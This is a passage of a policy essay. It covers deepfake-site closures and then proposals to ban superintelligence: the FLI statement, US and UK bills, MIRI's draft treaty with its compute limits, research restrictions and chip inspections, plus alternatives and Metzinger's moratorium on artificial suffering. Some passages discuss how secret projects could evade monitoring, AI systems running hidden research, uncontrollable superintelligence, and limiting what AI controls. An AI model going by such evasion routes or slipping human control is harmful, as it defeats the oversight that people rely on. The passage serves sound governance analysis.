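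This is strong evidence of displacement but much weaker evidence that the closures backfired, because the tools were improving at the same time. *Deepfakes on Demand* found a drastic increase in deepfake models after the release of Flux, a better open image model, in August 2024. Forums would probably have grown in 2025 even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open, and perhaps by more. Also, a model copied to CivArchive remains available but may not have as many users as before.

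Nobody seems to have measured the total number of sexual deepfakes before and after any of these events. Researchers can count forum posts, uploaded models and visits to websites, but people also make images on their own computers and send them privately. Without a total, researchers can't tell how much of the growth on other sites replaced what had disappeared and how much was new.

The studies also track the people most likely to move to another site. Someone who posts regularly on a deepfake forum treats it as a hobby and knows others who can recommend a new site. A fourteen-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if the first few search results don't work, just as most of the Beijing students ignored foreign news that took a little effort to find. In a Save the Children survey that Mantzarlis cites, one in five young people in Spain said that someone had targeted them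 with a deepfake nude while they were under 18. If classmates made many of those images, blocking the easiest sites could prevent much of the harm even if the forums carried on. Repeating the survey after the sites had been hard to reach for a year would test the EU's ban better than counting forum posts.

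## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence and the research towards it

A ban on superintelligence would have to stop the work before a system is built, like the proposed ban on mirror life. Regulators can check whether a website makes fake nudes by uploading a test photograph, but they have no such test for superintelligence, and supporters of a ban think that testing a finished system would be too late. Unlike mirror bacteria, which have no commercial backers, superintelligence is an openly stated goal of several leading AI companies.

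### The statement and the bills

The campaign's best-known text is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

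The institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this result. However, respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and probably few had considered what they would lose under a ban.

The statement does not specify who would decide when its two conditions are met, or what share of scientists or voters would be enough. A ban on these terms could end next year or never, whereas the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments was to end with a conference. The vagueness may have been useful in a one-sentence appeal, since it let people as different as Hinton and Bannon sign.

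In September 2026, allies of the campaigners introduced bills in two countries. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

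The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It would create new criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government declined to support the bill but did not rule out narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

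The two bills define superintelligence differently. Sanders and Casar's bill covers any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best models of 2026 arguably qualify, so the permanent ban might cover products now on sale. The British bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security by getting round human authorities. This is closer to what campaigners fear, but a company can't easily show, before training a system, that the system will lack this ability.

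### The MIRI draft and its limits on training

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, which the United States and China would sign first and other countries would then join. The treaty is meant to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

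Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by their capabilities. But nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so their draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
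| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, when retraining a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban's limit would be lower than the computation used for a model that is nearly two years old. Companies could keep running the models they already have. The treaty's technical body could allow training runs above the limit for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

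Inspectors would enforce these limits by monitoring the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the first threshold, but reaching the second would be impractical.

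### Which research the draft restricts

Limits on computing would not hold for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls threefold each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If a model takes 10^24 operations to train today, an equally good one would take 10^22 after about four years at the threefold rate, or after a little over a year at the sixtyfold rate.

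The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

1. training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
2. methods for training outside monitored facilities, for example across many small clusters, or for evading the limits on computing;
3. better ways to manufacture AI chips;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

It leaves alone research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, if the work does not advance general abilities.

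Restricted research is either controlled or prohibited. Scientists may do controlled research if their government monitors it and lets an international Research Controls division review it. Nobody may do, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research.

The draft doesn't sort examples into the two categories. Its commentary mentions more efficient chips and more efficient training as things to prohibit, so a new design that made general-purpose models ten times cheaper to train would almost certainly be illegal. Controlled research is harder to illustrate, but it might include a study of how existing models reason, since the findings could help people make models either safer or more capable.

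The Research Controls division would define which research is restricted and could revise that definition. The United States and China, the only initial members of the treaty's Executive Council, could each veto a change. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change the definition or the computing limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

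A flexible boundary is sensible in a field that moves so fast, but it lets officials who have not yet been appointed decide much of the law's content. The American rules on dangerous virus research show how much can depend on such officials. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they hope to keep the restrictions narrow.

The MIRI draft cites the born-secret doctrine for nuclear information as a precedent, though it concedes that a precedent shows only that a measure is feasible, not that it is effective. The comparison is also weaker than it looks because the American government employed most of the nuclear experts and controlled the uranium, whereas companies employ the AI experts and thousands of people already know how to train a model. The draft would also go further than the doctrine by forbidding the research itself,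 even if unpublished.

### A university group and a cheaper method

Suppose researchers at a university are building a program to read X-rays. They own eight H100s, half the limit, so no inspector watches their chips, and their training runs are too small to need approval. They discover that their training method also works for general-purpose models. It needs only a tenth as many operations as existing methods and runs well on gaming computers.

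Under the 2025 draft, the group has done nothing wrong so far, because medical diagnosis is exempt. MIRI's staff have also published a broader version in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Article VIII* of that version restricts any training method optimised for consumer hardware, whatever its purpose, and all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. A group that set out to train its X-ray program on gaming computers would have needed permission from the start, or might have been breaking the law.

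The discovery itself falls under the first kind of restricted research in both versions. Each country must have a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries, so the group should contact its national agency, which passes the report to the Research Controls division. If the division prohibits the method, the professor can't teach it and a doctoral student can't put it in a thesis.

The draft lets each country set its own penalties but requires them to be strong enough to deter people. Scher and colleagues cite prison sentences under the 1946 Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, and suggest in a footnote that countries might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The X-ray group's work is far from such an attempt. But the draft doesn't promise immunity to people who report their own discoveries, so some would not report them.

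The director-general would probably have to tighten the limits on chips as well. With the new method, 16 H100s could match the results of a 10^24-operation run in 73 days instead of two years. Making this take two years again would require cutting the largest permitted unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to fewer than two. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), one H100 is as powerful as three to ten typical home computers, so inspectors would have to look for clusters about as powerful as a small office's computers. If either the United States or China objected, the old limit would return after thirty days.

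Afterwards, officials could interview the researchers and monitor where they work. The online version of *Article IX* adds monitoring of their "whereabouts". Scher and colleagues also mention the programme that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful jobs after the Cold War. A well-paid job may do more than an interview to keep a researcher from selling the method.

The reporting system has a serious flaw because it would send a method too dangerous to publish straight to the United States and China, the two governments most able to exploit it. Every signatory has a representative in the Research Controls division, and the technical body must pass everything it receives to those two governments. Under the American born-secret rules, by contrast, a nuclear discovery reaches only one government. The treaty could fix this by letting the division circulate a description of what a method does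 without the method itself, although the two governments might not trust a summary.

### Inspecting chips and inspecting ideas

Chip inspections would probably not catch the group if it said nothing. Scher, the draft's lead author, cites a study that found about half the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024, had taken fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

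Large numbers of chips are much easier to find than training methods. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. A training method needs no factory and uses no electricity until somebody runs it, and two people can develop one and keep it in their heads.

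A small group needs to find out whether its method works for large models. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in big ones, and some of the most important innovations help far more at large scale. A serious test would need a large, monitored cluster, where inspectors would compare the training code with a list of approved methods. This check may be the draft's best protection against secret research, because it doesn't depend on catching researchers while they work. It fails if a country has a large cluster that the inspectors don't know about.

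Scher's paper lists 28 ways to verify or encourage compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors who work inside AI companies, automated review of code, sting operations and lie detectors. The American financial regulator's programme, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, is a good model for whistleblower rewards, but scientists have never established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could use some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

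The number of people officials would have to monitor depends on how broadly they define the group. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff and that 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Perhaps a few hundred people are critical to building the best models. Even this narrowest useful group would be much larger than the few dozen cryptographers involved in the NSA's voluntary review in the 1980s, and it would include people in rival countries.

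A research ban could work fairly well without catching everyone, because most researchers want a legal career and investors would not fund a crime. Scher informally estimates that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold saving would take about 42 years instead of four at the threefold-a-year rate, and about 11 years at the sixtyfold rate. These figures assume that the people who carry on are no better than average and do the work themselves.

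### When AI does the research

AI systems may soon make that second assumption false. Today a secret project needs both chips and experts, and a government could notice if its rival's best researchers suddenly stopped publishing, as Flerov noticed in 1942. If AI systems could do the research, the project would no longer need the experts. It could run a thousand copies of a model instead of hiring people who would be risking their careers and might tell outside colleagues or family about the work.

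Scher points out that AI systems are in one way easier to control, because inspectors can read everything a model writes without invading a person's privacy. But inspectors can do this only on chips they know about. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that running it afterwards takes only a few. A country that declared all its large data centres could still hide a very productive research team in one room.

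Destroying the model would not solve the problem either. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on a cheap disk, and a developer makes many copies during ordinary training. No country could prove to another that it had deleted them all. The American bill's provision for supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence" has the same difficulty.

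For these reasons Barnett wants governments to keep the option of a ban open by tracking chips now, even if they never impose one. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much by themselves, which made monitoring easier. That judgement already looks out of date, because models that can find new attacks on widely used cryptography can probably also find better training methods. If so, a treaty signed in 2027 would need to cover the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would make it harder to keep the draft's promise that people could go on using today's AI.

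### Why a country might comply, or cheat

An American ban by itself would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese halt might last a couple of years before another country caught up. They therefore want a treaty that nearly every state joins.

People often object that no state would give up the advantage of superintelligence. Sobel replies in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built with today's methods, so it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to examine whether pausing goes against a state's interests.

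A hypothetical example shows why the perceived danger matters. Suppose two countries each value winning the race to build superintelligence at 100, losing it at −50 and a catastrophe at −1,000. Let *p* be the chance that the winner causes a catastrophe. A shared halt is worth 0 to each, and if both race, they are equally likely to win.

- Racing is worth 25(1 − p) − 1,000p to each country. Both would prefer a shared halt if *p* is above about 2.4%.
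- Cheating while the other country halts is worth 100(1 − p) − 1,000p. This beats the halt unless *p* is above about 9%.
- If the other country races anyway, racing is always better than halting, because the catastrophe is equally likely either way and losing is worse than winning.

A leader who puts the danger from superintelligence at 5% would want a treaty but would also want to cheat on it, so inspectors would have to deter cheating. A leader who puts it at 15% would not want to cheat and would only need reassurance that the other side had stopped. Joliot-Curie lacked that kind of reassurance in 1939, when he refused to keep fission research secret partly because he doubted that other laboratories would. Persuading leaders of the danger may therefore improve compliance as much as better inspections would, though leaders who wrongly think they can control a superintelligence would still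 have a reason to build one.

The MIRI draft requires the consensus of the Executive Council for a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries could still use satellites and spies. But these two countries are the most likely to have a secret data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

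If milder measures failed, the draft would allow countries to sabotage or bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence. They could act on "credible evidence" without the council's prior approval, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that states would do this anyway and that clear rules would reduce misuse. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. But evidence about AI would usually be weaker than evidence about a uranium plant, because an illegal laboratory may look like any other office with a computer room. A mistaken strike by one nuclear power on another could itself cause a catastrophe.

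### Power, benefits and safety research

Such a treaty would concentrate power in the American and Chinese governments, which would run it. Only signatories could own large clusters of AI chips, and no rule could change without the consent of both governments. A country that withdrew would have to give up its chips or disable them. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence controlled by between one and ten people. This is a fair reply if superintelligence is both close and controllable. If it is decades away, the treaty would create surveillance and dependence now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

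Requiring consensus would also make the ban hard to lift. The draft suggests ending it once researchers have solved alignment problems for years and experts agree on the methods. These conditions are more specific than those in the 2025 statement, but either the United States or China could keep the ban in place by refusing to agree that they had been met.

The lost benefits would be large. A halt at 10^24 operations would almost certainly have prevented Mythos, whose users have found thousands of serious software flaws, and the models that found the weaknesses in cryptography. It would therefore have prevented new means of both attack and defence. Delayed medicines would be a further loss, though not an example of prohibition backfiring.

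It is less clear whether a ban would hold back safety research. Researchers could still study existing models, and the technical body could approve exceptions for safety evaluations. But some problems may appear only in more capable systems, and better ways to control a model's behaviour often make it more useful too. Some AI companies hope AI will do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, since a model good enough to solve the problem might already be too dangerous to trust. It might still work, but the companies have not published detailed plans that outsiders could check.

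### Resilience and other alternatives

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think slow adaptation by people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They reject both a defence of the status quo and the expectation that superintelligence will remake society. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

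Resilience here means being able to withstand an attack or accident, whatever its cause. Examples include moving to post-quantum cryptography and stockpiling vaccines. These measures don't require anyone to define superintelligence or trust China, and they remain useful if a ban fails.

MIRI answers that some attacks cost much less than any defence, perhaps including biological weapons. Even where defence can eventually win, attackers may have years before it is ready. The slow replacement of elliptic curves supports this. But the same case also supports Kapoor and colleagues, because the warning came while an attack was still too expensive for almost everyone, and defenders started work at once.

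The disagreement is mostly about how fast a very capable system could do irreversible harm. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that to do such harm, a system would have to find a flaw, get the information and access to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. How hard each step is depends on the system and what people have connected it to. The paper argues that governments should therefore restrict what AI systems know and control instead of how intelligent they are. It acknowledges that a superintelligence might work out much of what people had withheld, and that companies have a reason to loosen the restrictions because restricted systems are less useful.

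*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that steering AI development may be more feasible than restricting capabilities. It recommends bringing Chinese experts into international forums on AI safety, because every country has a reason to share a solution to alignment. MIRI also suggests starting with modest steps on the path to a treaty, including secure communication between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of large training runs. Governments that disagree about a ban could therefore take some of the same first steps.

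American competition law may hinder a voluntary slowdown by AI companies. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. A law ordering a pause would largely remove this problem, because companies obeying it would not be making a deal with each other.

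### A ban for the sake of the AI

*Artificial Suffering* (2021), by the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Metzinger fears that people might build systems that can suffer and then copy them in enormous numbers. No accepted theory of consciousness would allow the builders to determine whether their systems could suffer.

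Metzinger suggests that a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious, have a model of itself, be able to have unpleasant states, and be unable to recognise its self-model as a model, so that it experiences those states as its own. He wants researchers to refine the conditions and narrow the moratorium as they learn more.

His ban would cover different systems from MIRI's. It would allow a superintelligence that felt nothing, however dangerous, but forbid even a small, obedient program that could feel pain. Making society more resilient would not replace the ban, because the harm would fall on the system itself even if society stayed safe. For the same reason, a country could not excuse building machines that suffer by pointing out that a rival was building them too.

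The ban would be even harder to enforce than a limit on capabilities. Inspectors can test whether a model writes better code than its predecessor, but a model's description of pain doesn't show that it suffers, because models learn to describe pain from human writing. The word "knowingly" also gives developers a reason not to check their models for signs of suffering, since finding any would force them to stop, and without checking they could plead ignorance. A moratorium could require developers to check, but someone would first have to decide what counts as evidence of suffering.
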